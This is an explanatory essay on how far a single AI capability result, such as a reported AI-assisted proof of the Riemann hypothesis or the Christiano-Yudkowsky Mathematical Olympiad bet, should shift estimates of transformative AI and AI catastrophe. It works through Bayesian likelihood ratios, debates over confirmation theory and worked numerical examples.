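# How much a single AI capability result should change estimates of advanced AI risk

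## A capability result and the beliefs it might change

A capability result is a reported finding that an AI system can do a certain task, or can do it better or faster than before. Examples include a medal in a mathematics competition and a record score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Forecasters, researchers and news readers use such results to judge when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Nobody can observe these outcomes yet, and people disagree about how far a single result should change those judgements. Confirmation theory is the philosophical study of how evidence supports hypotheses, and its central tool, Bayes' theorem, takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

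The Riemann hypothesis is a good case to work with. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a particular function and bears on how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Lean's users and developers spent the next day checking the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people compiled it, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent proof checkers accepted the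 proof. The hypothesis was the most famous of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people working with them, solved within a few months, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

Suppose three people read this news. The first says that a theorem about prime numbers proves nothing about dangerous AI, the second is alarmed, and the third wants to know how likely such a proof was beforehand.

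The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has published an argument close to the dismissive reader's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it shows little about AI outside mathematics. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude could draw on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus sees nothing like that in medicine, business or robotics. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he thinks led to little else. But Marcus was writing about generality and commercial value, and concluding that the proof has no bearing on danger requires a further step that he didn't take.

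*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI safety advocate who found the result alarming. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that may go further. He expects the methods to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including AI research. He also stressed that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, so nobody could say that the AI had merely solved a famous problem that happened to suit it.

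According to Williams, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven famous problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. An earlier attempt on it had not looked promising either. Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a result on a related question, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." But the night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls replying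 that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore.

### Four claims that a result might bear on

Much of the quarrel comes from people talking about different claims. At least four are in play:

1. This system can do this task.
2. AI is becoming generally capable.
3. Transformative AI will arrive by a given date.
4. Advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

The Lean checks leave almost no doubt that the task was completed, but it is less clear what "this system" was. Marcus thinks that current AI could not have found the proof alone. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he set up the line of attack and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." Whether the AI worked alone affects how forecasts are scored. The November proof does not meet the terms of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, which requires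 an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. It does meet the terms of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of 339 experts, which asked whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving it.

Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less about general capability than they appear to. Both think the methods work where a machine can check the answer. Marcus thinks such checking is straightforward in mathematics but hard to get elsewhere, while Yudkowsky thinks it is possible in many more areas, including improving AI. How widely such checking is possible is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger question. Williams describes a world in which Marcus is right, and models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

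A claim about when advanced AI will arrive needs a definition of what will arrive as well as a date. AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive and, separately, how AI would affect society by 2040. One can come well before the other. The forecaster in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that capabilities grow faster than they are put to use. For example, he expects self-driving cars nearly everywhere eventually, but only after one city after another has dealt with its regulations. A proof might therefore be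 good evidence of how fast AI's capabilities are growing but poor evidence of how soon they will be widely used.

Catastrophe needs a definition too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines it as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Someone can change their estimate of when advanced AI will arrive without changing their estimate of this risk. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) accepts that the proof points to short timelines but denies that it should raise anyone's probability of doom, because Claude worked on a superhuman problem for weeks, largely unsupervised, with no reported misbehavior. Whether or not Snider is right, people need to specify which belief they mean before asking how much the result should change it.

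### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

A credence is the probability a person gives a claim. An update is a change in credence in response to new evidence. Updates are easiest to calculate in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each side once E is known:

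P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H given E) = P(E given not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Divide the top line by the bottom one. P(E) cancels, and what is left is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2035, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. They then judge a new capability result to be three times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by then as if it won't. Their new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new probability, 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

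The same calculation can be done by counting 1,000 imagined futures. Transformative AI arrives by 2035 in 200 of them and doesn't in the other 800. The result appears in 60% of the 200, which is 120 futures, and in 20% of the 800, which is 160. Someone who has seen the result must be in one of these 280 futures, and transformative AI arrives by 2035 in 120 of them, or 43%.

Before the event, the chance of the result in this example was 280 in 1,000, or 28%, but that figure alone does not determine the update. If the result had occurred in 28% of the futures where the hypothesis is true and 28% of those where it is false, it would have been just as surprising, but the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the credence would have stayed at 20%. To update on the proof, a reader needs to know how probable it was if the hypothesis is true and how probable it was if the hypothesis is false.

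Bits measure the strength of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, two bits multiply them by four, and a likelihood ratio of 3 is about 1.6 bits. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and its bits are negative. The table, again an illustration, applies a ratio of 3 to different starting estimates.

| Starting credence | Starting odds | Odds after a ratio of 3 | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3% |
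| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 96% |

All four have received the same 1.6 bits of evidence, but one has moved by two percentage points and another by 25. They could easily accuse each other of under- or overreacting even though they agree entirely on how strong the evidence is. Some of the argument over the Riemann proof is probably this kind of disagreement.

The unit can also measure how much people have changed their estimates. Mowshowitz quotes an observation that, within a week, the probability real-money markets gave to P versus NP, another Millennium problem, being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. The odds therefore rose by a factor of at least 19, or more than four bits. Mowshowitz thinks the markets overreacted, but also that 5% was too low. If so, part of the jump corrected an earlier mistake.

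Each of the four claims has its own starting odds and its own likelihood ratio. The ratio is very large for "this system can do this task", because a false proof would be very unlikely to get past that many checkers. The ratios for the other three claims have to be estimated by judgement.

### Probabilities for things that happen once

On the strict frequency view, which the mathematician Richard von Mises defended, a probability belongs to a long series of similar events. For example, a casino can find the chance of a red number by spinning the wheel ten thousand times. The twenty-first century can't be rerun, so on this view the "probability" that AI causes a catastrophe is meaningless.

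In Bayesian reasoning, a probability can measure how strongly a person expects something, as shown by the bets they would consider fair. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed why such expectations still have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives 60% to a claim and also 60% to its denial. They should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. Together the tickets would cost $1.20 and return only $1, whether or not the claim is true.

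A consistent set of credences can still be very wrong, and a single outcome seldom shows whether it is. In August 2026 the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, but David Crowley won (Grigera Naón, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, 2026). The forecast may have been bad, but it may also have been good, since about one in twenty such favourites should lose. Finding out requires collecting many forecasts and checking whether the things given a 95% chance happen about 95% of the time. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a check of this kind on about a million resolved questions. The forecasts generally matched the rate at which events occurred, but they were systematically biased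 in some of the most consequential areas.

Critics can fairly reply that this record comes from the wrong sort of question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that three years later, it could score them only on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved, so their long-term forecasts remain unscored. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) similarly worries in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how much that skill declines on unusual ones.

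Critics also complain of false precision. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where one knows the chances, and uncertainty, where one doesn't. A figure like 20% can make uncertainty look like risk. One remedy is to use a range. For example, a likelihood ratio of 3 turns a credence of 10% to 40% into one of 25% to 67%, which is still vague but clearly higher. If the ratio is also vague, say from 1.5 to 6, the resulting range is 14% to 80%. The critics have a point, since a range that wide includes both dismissive and alarmed views.

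The ratio is hard to pin down mostly because of its denominator, the probability of the Riemann proof if transformative AI will not arrive by 2035. Transformative AI might not arrive by then because governments ban it, because businesses take decades to adopt it, or because AI gets very good at whatever a machine can check and stalls on everything else. A proof in 2026 would be unsurprising in any of these cases, but much more surprising if the methods were about to stop working altogether. So the ratio depends on which kind of delay a person had in mind.

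Any view about how much the proof should change estimates of the danger implies a likelihood ratio, even if it is stated without numbers. A reader who says that the proof changes nothing is committed to a ratio of 1, which means the proof was just as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That might be right, but it needs an argument as much as a ratio of 3 does.

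## Evidence that supports a hypothesis without proving it

The Riemann proof can be evidence of transformative AI even though it proves nothing about it. A theorem about the zeros of a function is logically compatible with transformative AI arriving in 2030, in 2130 or never, but almost all evidence falls short of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) traces this point to David Hume. In most cases of interest, many rival hypotheses fit everything a person knows, so the evidence can't single one out with certainty. This is true even of the evidence for theories in physics and medicine. Similarly, a fingerprint on a safe doesn't prove who robbed it, since an innocent person may have touched the safe the day before, but detectives are still right to look for fingerprints.

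### Probable and more probable

People often run together two questions when they ask whether evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Rudolf Carnap, one of the founders of modern confirmation theory, separated them in the 1962 preface to *Logical Foundations of Probability*, which Logins quotes in *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?*. Carnap used "firmness" for how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and "increase in firmness" for whether, and by how much, new evidence raises that probability. He thought that people who say "confirm" mean "making firmer" more often than "making firm", as Mayo (2013) notes in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox*.

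A positive test for a rare disease can make the disease much more probable and still leave it unlikely. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test flags 90% of the people who have it and 5% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90 in 5,085 chance of being ill, or 1.8%. That is about 18 times the initial probability of 0.1%, but the person is still almost certainly healthy.

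The philosopher Karl Popper made the same point with a die, in an example that Mayo repeats. Before anyone sees the roll, the chance of a six is 1/6. Learning that the number is even raises that chance to 1/3 and lowers the chance of a number other than six from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and counts against "not six", although "not six" is still twice as probable.

### The relevance criterion

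Most Bayesian philosophers define support by the increase. Evidence E supports hypothesis H when

P(H given E) > P(H)

This is the relevance criterion, and it amounts to saying that the likelihood ratio is above 1. To see why, divide both sides of Bayes' theorem by P(H):

P(H given E) / P(H) = P(E given H) / P(E)

So E supports H exactly when P(E given H) is greater than P(E). But P(E) is a weighted average of how probable the evidence is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false:

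P(E) = P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)

P(E) is the average of P(E given H) and P(E given not-H), weighted by the probabilities of H and not-H. If H is neither certain nor impossible, both weights are above zero, so the average lies between the two probabilities. P(E given H) is therefore above P(E) exactly when it is above P(E given not-H), meaning the likelihood ratio is above 1.

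It also follows that if E supports H, the absence of E must count against H. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A child says that their father abused them, and a forensic psychiatrist takes this as confirming the father's guilt. Had the child denied it, the psychiatrist would have taken that as confirmation too, reasoning that violence had frightened the child. Under the relevance criterion, the accusation and the denial can't both support his guilt. Similarly, someone who would have cited AI's continued failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that transformative AI is far off can't call its success irrelevant. The two effects need not be equally large, though. Nearly everyone expected another month without a proof, so it would have counted for very little.

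There is one kind of result that always supports a hypothesis. Suppose H entails E, meaning that E must be true if H is. Then P(E given H) is 1, and Bayes' theorem becomes

P(H given E) = P(H) / P(E)

Dividing P(H) by a number below 1 makes it larger, so any result that a hypothesis entails supports that hypothesis, provided the hypothesis had some chance of being true and the result was not already certain. Less expected results raise the probability more. A result that had a 50% chance doubles the probability of the hypothesis, and one that had a 10% chance multiplies it by ten.

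The hypothesis that AI will be able to do any intellectual work a person can by 2035 entails that AI will be able to win a gold medal in a mathematics competition for students by then. The first such medal was therefore evidence for the hypothesis to anyone who had doubted that AI could win one. This argument doesn't extend to an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No person has proved it in 167 years, so an AI that could do everything people can do might also fail. Judging whether such a proof supports the 2035 hypothesis requires estimating the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the proof would be if the 2035 hypothesis were true than if it were false.

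Support is also easy to get, because one result can support several hypotheses that can't all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an infection that antibiotics fail to cure. The failure makes bacteria a less likely cause, so it supports each of several competing viral diagnoses. The same can happen with AI forecasts. Suppose someone divides the future into three possibilities and thinks the Riemann proof had the following chances in each.

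| Possible future | Credence before | Chance of the proof | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2035 | 20% | 40% | 26% |
| AI masters what machines can check and stalls on the rest | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| AI progress soon stops almost everywhere | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The proof supports transformative AI by 2035, but it also supports the second future, which is close to what Marcus expects. The proof was equally likely under both, so their odds against each other are still 2 to 5. The likelihood ratio for transformative AI by 2035 is nevertheless above 1, because that future has gained probability at the expense of the third.

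### Irrelevant additions and lost consequences

The relevance criterion has some odd consequences. If a capability result supports "transformative AI by 2030", it also supports "transformative AI by 2030 and a Mars colony by 2030". Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, count an added claim X as irrelevant if it makes no difference to how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence:

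P(E given H and X) = P(E given H)

Dividing both sides by P(E) turns the left side into the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability of "H and X", and the right side into the factor by which it multiplies the probability of H. These factors are equal, so if the evidence raises the probability of H, it also raises the probability of "H and X".

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to transformative AI by 2030 and a 5% chance to a Mars colony by then, and thinks the two are independent. Their credence in both happening is 1%. They then see a capability result that, as in the earlier example, had a 60% chance of occurring if transformative AI is coming by 2030 and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their credence in transformative AI rises to 43%, as before, and their credence in both rises from 1% to 2.1%, while their credence in the Mars colony stays at 5%.

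Hawthorne and Fitelson accept that the combination gains support but prove that it gains less than the original hypothesis, whether support is measured by the difference between the old and new probabilities or by the likelihood ratio. In the example, the probability of the combination rises by about one percentage point, with a likelihood ratio of 2.2, while the probability of transformative AI rises by 23 points, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

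Mayo doesn't think this solves the problem. Suppose astronomers observe starlight bending as general relativity predicts. Their data would also support the combined claim that relativity is right about starlight and that the radioactivity of the water from Fukushima is within acceptable levels. Mayo isn't reassured that this combined claim gains less support than relativity alone. She thinks good evidence has to come from a severe test, one that would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were false. Observing starlight doesn't severely test the combined claim, because it can't show whether the part about the water is false.

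The extra support doesn't distort people's credences. The combination with Mars is still very improbable, and the evidence gives nobody a reason to bet on a colony. Mayo's complaint matters more when people talk about support for a whole scenario. A detailed story about the next five years might contain twenty predictions. When one comes true, the whole story gains support, and readers may start to believe the other nineteen even though they are still untested.

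Under the relevance criterion, evidence for a hypothesis is not always evidence for what the hypothesis entails. The philosopher Carl Hempel endorsed the principle that it always is, as The Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) records, but that principle would make a mathematics result evidence for almost anything. For example, if the result supports "transformative AI and a Mars colony", which entails "a Mars colony", it would also count as evidence for a Mars colony.

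Evidence can support a hypothesis while counting against something that hypothesis entails. If someone rolls a die out of sight and reports that the number is three or lower, the chance of a two doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, since only three faces are left. A two is an even number, yet the chance of an even number falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because the report also rules out four and six.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, news that a company's revenues went up supports the hypothesis that revenues went up throughout its industry. That hypothesis entails that a particular competitor's revenues went up. But the company may have grown by taking customers from that competitor, in which case the news makes the competitor's growth less likely.

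A hypothesis can never be more probable than something it entails, so if there is a 70% chance of rolling a two, there is at least a 70% chance of rolling an even number. But evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of everything it entails. For example, if someone thinks that AI would be more dangerous if it arrived later, a capability result might support "transformative AI arrives by 2035 and causes a catastrophe" without supporting "advanced AI causes a catastrophe".

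### Achinstein's objection

The philosopher Peter Achinstein thinks the relevance criterion lets far too much count as evidence. He argues in *Why Philosophical Theories of Evidence Are (and Ought To Be) Ignored* that scientists want a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that the standard theories of evidence are too weak to give them one.

Logins quotes the best-known example, from Achinstein's *The Book of Evidence* (2001). A lottery has 1,000 tickets, of which John owns 100 and Bill owns one. Before the draw, someone destroys every ticket except theirs. Bill's chance of winning rises almost tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 101, while John's rises from 10% to 99%. Under the relevance criterion, the destruction of the tickets is evidence that John won and also that Bill won. Achinstein finds the second claim absurd. He also points out that stepping into an elevator raises a person's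 chance of injury in an elevator accident from zero to about 1 in 6 million, but gives them no reason to think they will be injured.

Achinstein concludes that evidence must be a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that nothing can be a good reason to believe each of two incompatible hypotheses. On his view, something counts as evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis reaches some threshold of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence lends him some support by observing that it is natural to treat "evidence" and "reason to believe" as more or less synonymous. If the threshold is one half, the person in the table above, who went from 20% to 26%, has received no evidence that transformative AI will arrive by 2035.

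A high probability isn't enough for Achinstein either. If a man takes birth control pills, he very probably won't become pregnant, but the pills are no evidence of that, because it was just as probable before. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophy of Science Matters*, Achinstein also requires a very probable explanatory connection between the evidence and the hypothesis. Several contributors to the book find his conditions too strong.

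Even so, Achinstein doesn't require proof. Zarri, in *Should Scientists Ignore Philosophical Theories of Evidence?*, quotes him as wanting a good reason to believe, though "not necessarily a conclusive one". So by his standard too, the Riemann proof can be evidence for transformative AI without being conclusive. A reader who wants to use his standard to dismiss that evidence has to argue that transformative AI is still improbable, or that the proof has no suitable connection with it.

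Carnap and the philosopher Wesley Salmon offered a way to defend the relevance criterion by distinguishing two senses of "evidence." In one sense, the destroyed tickets are evidence that Bill won, and in the other they aren't. Achinstein denies that the word is ambiguous. A salary can be high and it can increase, he says, but "salary" has no separate sense meaning an increase in salary.

Logins agrees with Achinstein that the destroyed tickets are not evidence that Bill won. But he thinks "Bill won" is more supported than it was before, and that a hypothesis can become more supported without being supported, just as one sample of water can be purer than another without being pure. Achinstein seems to assume that nothing can have more support unless it has reached the threshold. Logins's answer seems better, since it explains both why it sounds wrong to call the tickets evidence for Bill and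 why Bill should be pleased to hear about them.

Roush (2004), in *Positive Relevance Defended*, notes that anyone troubled by the low probabilities can add a requirement that the hypothesis end up highly probable. Roush mainly disputes a different claim of Achinstein's, that evidence need not raise the probability of a hypothesis. Achinstein imagines that David takes a medicine that relieves his symptoms in 95% of cases, then a second one that works in 90% of cases and blocks the first. Achinstein thinks the second dose is strong evidence that David will recover, although it lowers the chance from 95% to 90%. Roush imagines a worried friend who knows about the first dose, is promised new evidence of David's recovery, and then hears about the second. The friend would be annoyed and slightly less confident than before. An impressive AI demonstration can likewise lower an estimate of risk if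 people had been expecting an even better one.

A threshold also fits badly with the way evidence builds up. Kenna, in a prize-winning undergraduate paper, points out that a theory often receives some support at first, then more, and only eventually enough to make it worth believing. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 1% and sees seven independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their credence is 39% after the sixth result and 56% after the seventh. A threshold of one half would imply that the first six results were not evidence and the seventh was, which is strange because all seven were equally strong. Achinstein could reply that the seven results together are the evidence, but people would still need a word, such as "support", for what each result contributed.

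Much of the disagreement between dismissive and alarmed readers comes from using "evidence" in different senses. When a dismissive reader says that the Riemann proof is no evidence of dangerous AI, they may be using Achinstein's sense and mean that it gives them no good reason to believe AI will cause a catastrophe. They could be right. But if they then conclude that the proof shouldn't raise anyone's estimate at all, they have switched to Carnap's second sense. An alarmed reader can make the reverse mistake by showing that the proof makes catastrophe more probable and then talking as though it were now probable. The reader who asks how likely the proof was beforehand can use the answer to work out how much the probability increased.

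For decisions about rare disasters, an increase in a hypothesis's probability often matters even if the hypothesis is still far too unlikely to believe. People insure their houses without good reason to believe they will burn down, and they should pay more for insurance if the risk doubles from 1% to 2%.

### How much support

All the usual measures of support give the same answer about whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but different answers about how much. The difference measure subtracts the old probability from the new one, P(H given E) − P(H). The ratio measure divides the new probability by the old one, P(H given E) / P(H). The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, P(E given H) / P(E given not H). For Popper's die, learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6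 to 1/3. The difference is 1/6, the ratio is 2 and the likelihood ratio is 2.5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a fourth measure, called relative distance. When evidence supports a hypothesis, this is the share of the distance from the prior probability to certainty that the evidence covers. The table shows all four measures for three people who receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

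| Old credence | New credence | Difference | Ratio | Relative distance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 1.98 | 1% | 2 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points | 1.33 | 33% | 2 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.05 | 47% | 2 |

By the difference measure, the person who started at 50% has received the most support. By the ratio measure it is the one who started at 1%, and by relative distance it is the one who started at 90%. Only the likelihood ratio is the same for all three. Each measure except the ratio measure has defenders among the philosophers surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia, and some think that different measures capture different things worth knowing. Fitelson argues in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* that a great many arguments about the strength of evidence depend on an often unstated choice of measure. The Mars colony problem is an example,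 since adding the colony to the hypothesis does not reduce its support by the ratio measure.

The ratio measure also gives different sizes to the same update, depending on whether it is applied to a hypothesis or to its denial. Someone who moves from 90% to 95% on a hypothesis also moves from 10% to 5% on its being false. The first probability rises by only about 6%, while the second halves. The likelihood ratio is about 2 for the hypothesis and about 1/2 for its denial, which is roughly one bit in each direction.

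The difference measure gives odd results when evidence arrives in stages. Roush discusses a case in which the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* each report that Bill Clinton owns 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery. Suppose that a reader starts out 50% confident that he owns them, that the newspapers investigated independently, and that each report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first report raises the reader's confidence to 91%, a gain of 41 points, and the second raises it to 99%, a gain of 8. The difference measure therefore rates whichever report is read first as stronger evidence, although each has a likelihood ratio of 10 in either order.

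These are good reasons to use the likelihood ratio when comparing how strong two people think a piece of evidence is. But the ratio can still depend partly on what they believed beforehand, because "not-H" usually covers several possibilities. The person in the earlier table gave 20% to transformative AI by 2035, 50% to AI stalling on whatever machines can't check, and 30% to progress stopping almost everywhere. For them, the Riemann proof had a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in favour of transformative AI. Suppose someone else also gives 20% to transformative AI, but 10% to the stall and 70% to progress stopping. Both people agree about how likely the proof was in each future, but for the second person the ratio is 2.9. The second person ends up at 42% instead of 26%, because they gave far more probability to the future where a proof was unlikely.

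## How large an update one result justifies

People who argue about a capability result often estimate only half of the likelihood ratio. An alarmed reader might reason that an AI on its way to transforming the world would win mathematics medals, and that an AI has now won one. This reader has considered how probable the medal was if transformative AI is coming soon, but not how probable it was if transformative AI is still far off. Depending on that second probability, the same result can be very weak or very strong evidence. The table illustrates this with three hypothetical people who each start with a 20% credence in transformative AI by 2035 and think a certain result had a 60% chance of occurring if transformative AI arrives by then.

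| Chance of the result if transformative AI won't arrive by 2035 | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% |
| 5% | 12 | 75% |

Readers who dismiss a result tend to leave out how likely it was if the hypothesis is true. They point out that a machine can win a medal, as Deep Blue won at chess, without being about to transform anything. This shows that the result could have occurred even if the hypothesis is false, but not that it was equally likely either way, which would be a likelihood ratio of 1.

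How surprising a result is matters mainly because it limits how far a credence can rise. The probability of the result given the hypothesis can't be more than 1, so the result can multiply the hypothesis's probability by at most 1 divided by the result's prior probability. A result that had an 80% chance can therefore raise a credence of 20% to at most 25%. A result that had an 8% chance could raise the same credence to certainty, but it could also leave it unchanged.

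### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making advanced AI safe, once gave an AI capability result an 8% chance and wrote down beforehand how he would update if it happened. The forecast concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six hard problems. In November 2021, he and Yudkowsky were debating how AI would develop and found that they disagreed about when an AI would win a gold medal there. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of their bet.

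Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. They took their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such an AI, but Yudkowsky disliked its rule that the AI had to be open-source before the contest and stood by his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025." Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He said he would not consider a bronze or silver medal significant.

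They bet what Christiano called epistemic credit, which he measured in bits. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome was 92% and Yudkowsky's was 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had reached a gold-medal score. A commenter on Christiano's post at first doubted that OpenAI's result met the terms of the bet, but a prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and another commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed it. Both AIs solved five of the six problems and failed on the last and hardest. Christiano therefore lost on the gold medal, but the event to which he gave 4% did not happen.

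### Christiano's updates, worked out

Christiano had written that a win would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his credence in a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, from 30% to 50%. It would also suggest that he had been too sure of his picture of the future in general.

A credence of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3. The odds double, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Together with the 8% he gave to the win, this fixes how probable he must have thought it in each case. Write H for transformative AI by 2040 and E for the gold medal:

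P(E given H) = P(H given E) × P(E) / P(H) = 0.40 × 0.08 / 0.25 = 12.8%

P(E given not-H) = P(not-H given E) × P(E) / P(not-H) = 0.60 × 0.08 / 0.75 = 6.4%

These two figures follow from others that Christiano published. They imply that he thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely even if transformative AI would arrive by 2040. That is reasonable, since 2040 was 15 years after the last contest in the bet, and few people in 2022 were working on AI that proves theorems.

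The same figures show how he should have updated if no AI had won gold:

P(H given not-E) = 0.25 × (1 − 0.128) / (1 − 0.08) = 23.7%

The win raised the estimate by 15 percentage points, from 25% to 40%, whereas a failure would have lowered it by only 1.3 points, to 23.7%. This difference doesn't indicate bias, because a failure was much more likely (92%, against 8% for a win). Conservation of expected evidence requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences one expects to have later, weighted by their probabilities, and 8% of 40% plus 92% of 23.7% is 25%.

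Someone less surprised than Christiano could have made the same update. Suppose someone shared his 25% estimate for transformative AI by 2040 and his ratio of 2, but gave the gold medal a 16% chance, as Yudkowsky did. They would then have given it a 25.6% chance if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 and a 12.8% chance if it wouldn't. After the win, they too would be at 40%. Their higher forecast would have changed the result only if no AI had won, in which case they would have fallen to 22.1% instead of Christiano's 23.7%.

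For hard takeoff, the rise from 30% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Christiano thus treated the medal as slightly stronger evidence about how suddenly AI would improve than about when it would transform the world. He thought it would provide little evidence on some other questions, such as whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate from.

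Yudkowsky's one bit of credit also comes from a ratio of 2, but this is a coincidence. The credit is based on two forecasts of the win, Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8%, whereas the update on transformative AI is based on the win's probability in two possible futures, 12.8% and 6.4%. Christiano first wrote that people who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet was between two people who had each thought for a few hours and was imperfect evidence about which of their broader views was right. He moved the claim about doubling to a footnote.

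### Was a ratio of 2 about right?

AI could have won a gold medal in ways that had little to do with transformative AI. Christiano expected that programs with no general ability could solve most geometry problems and many inequalities, and the bet gave AI four chances at a lucky set of problems. One commenter, an IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, thought that in 2015 a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points even if it was nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem.

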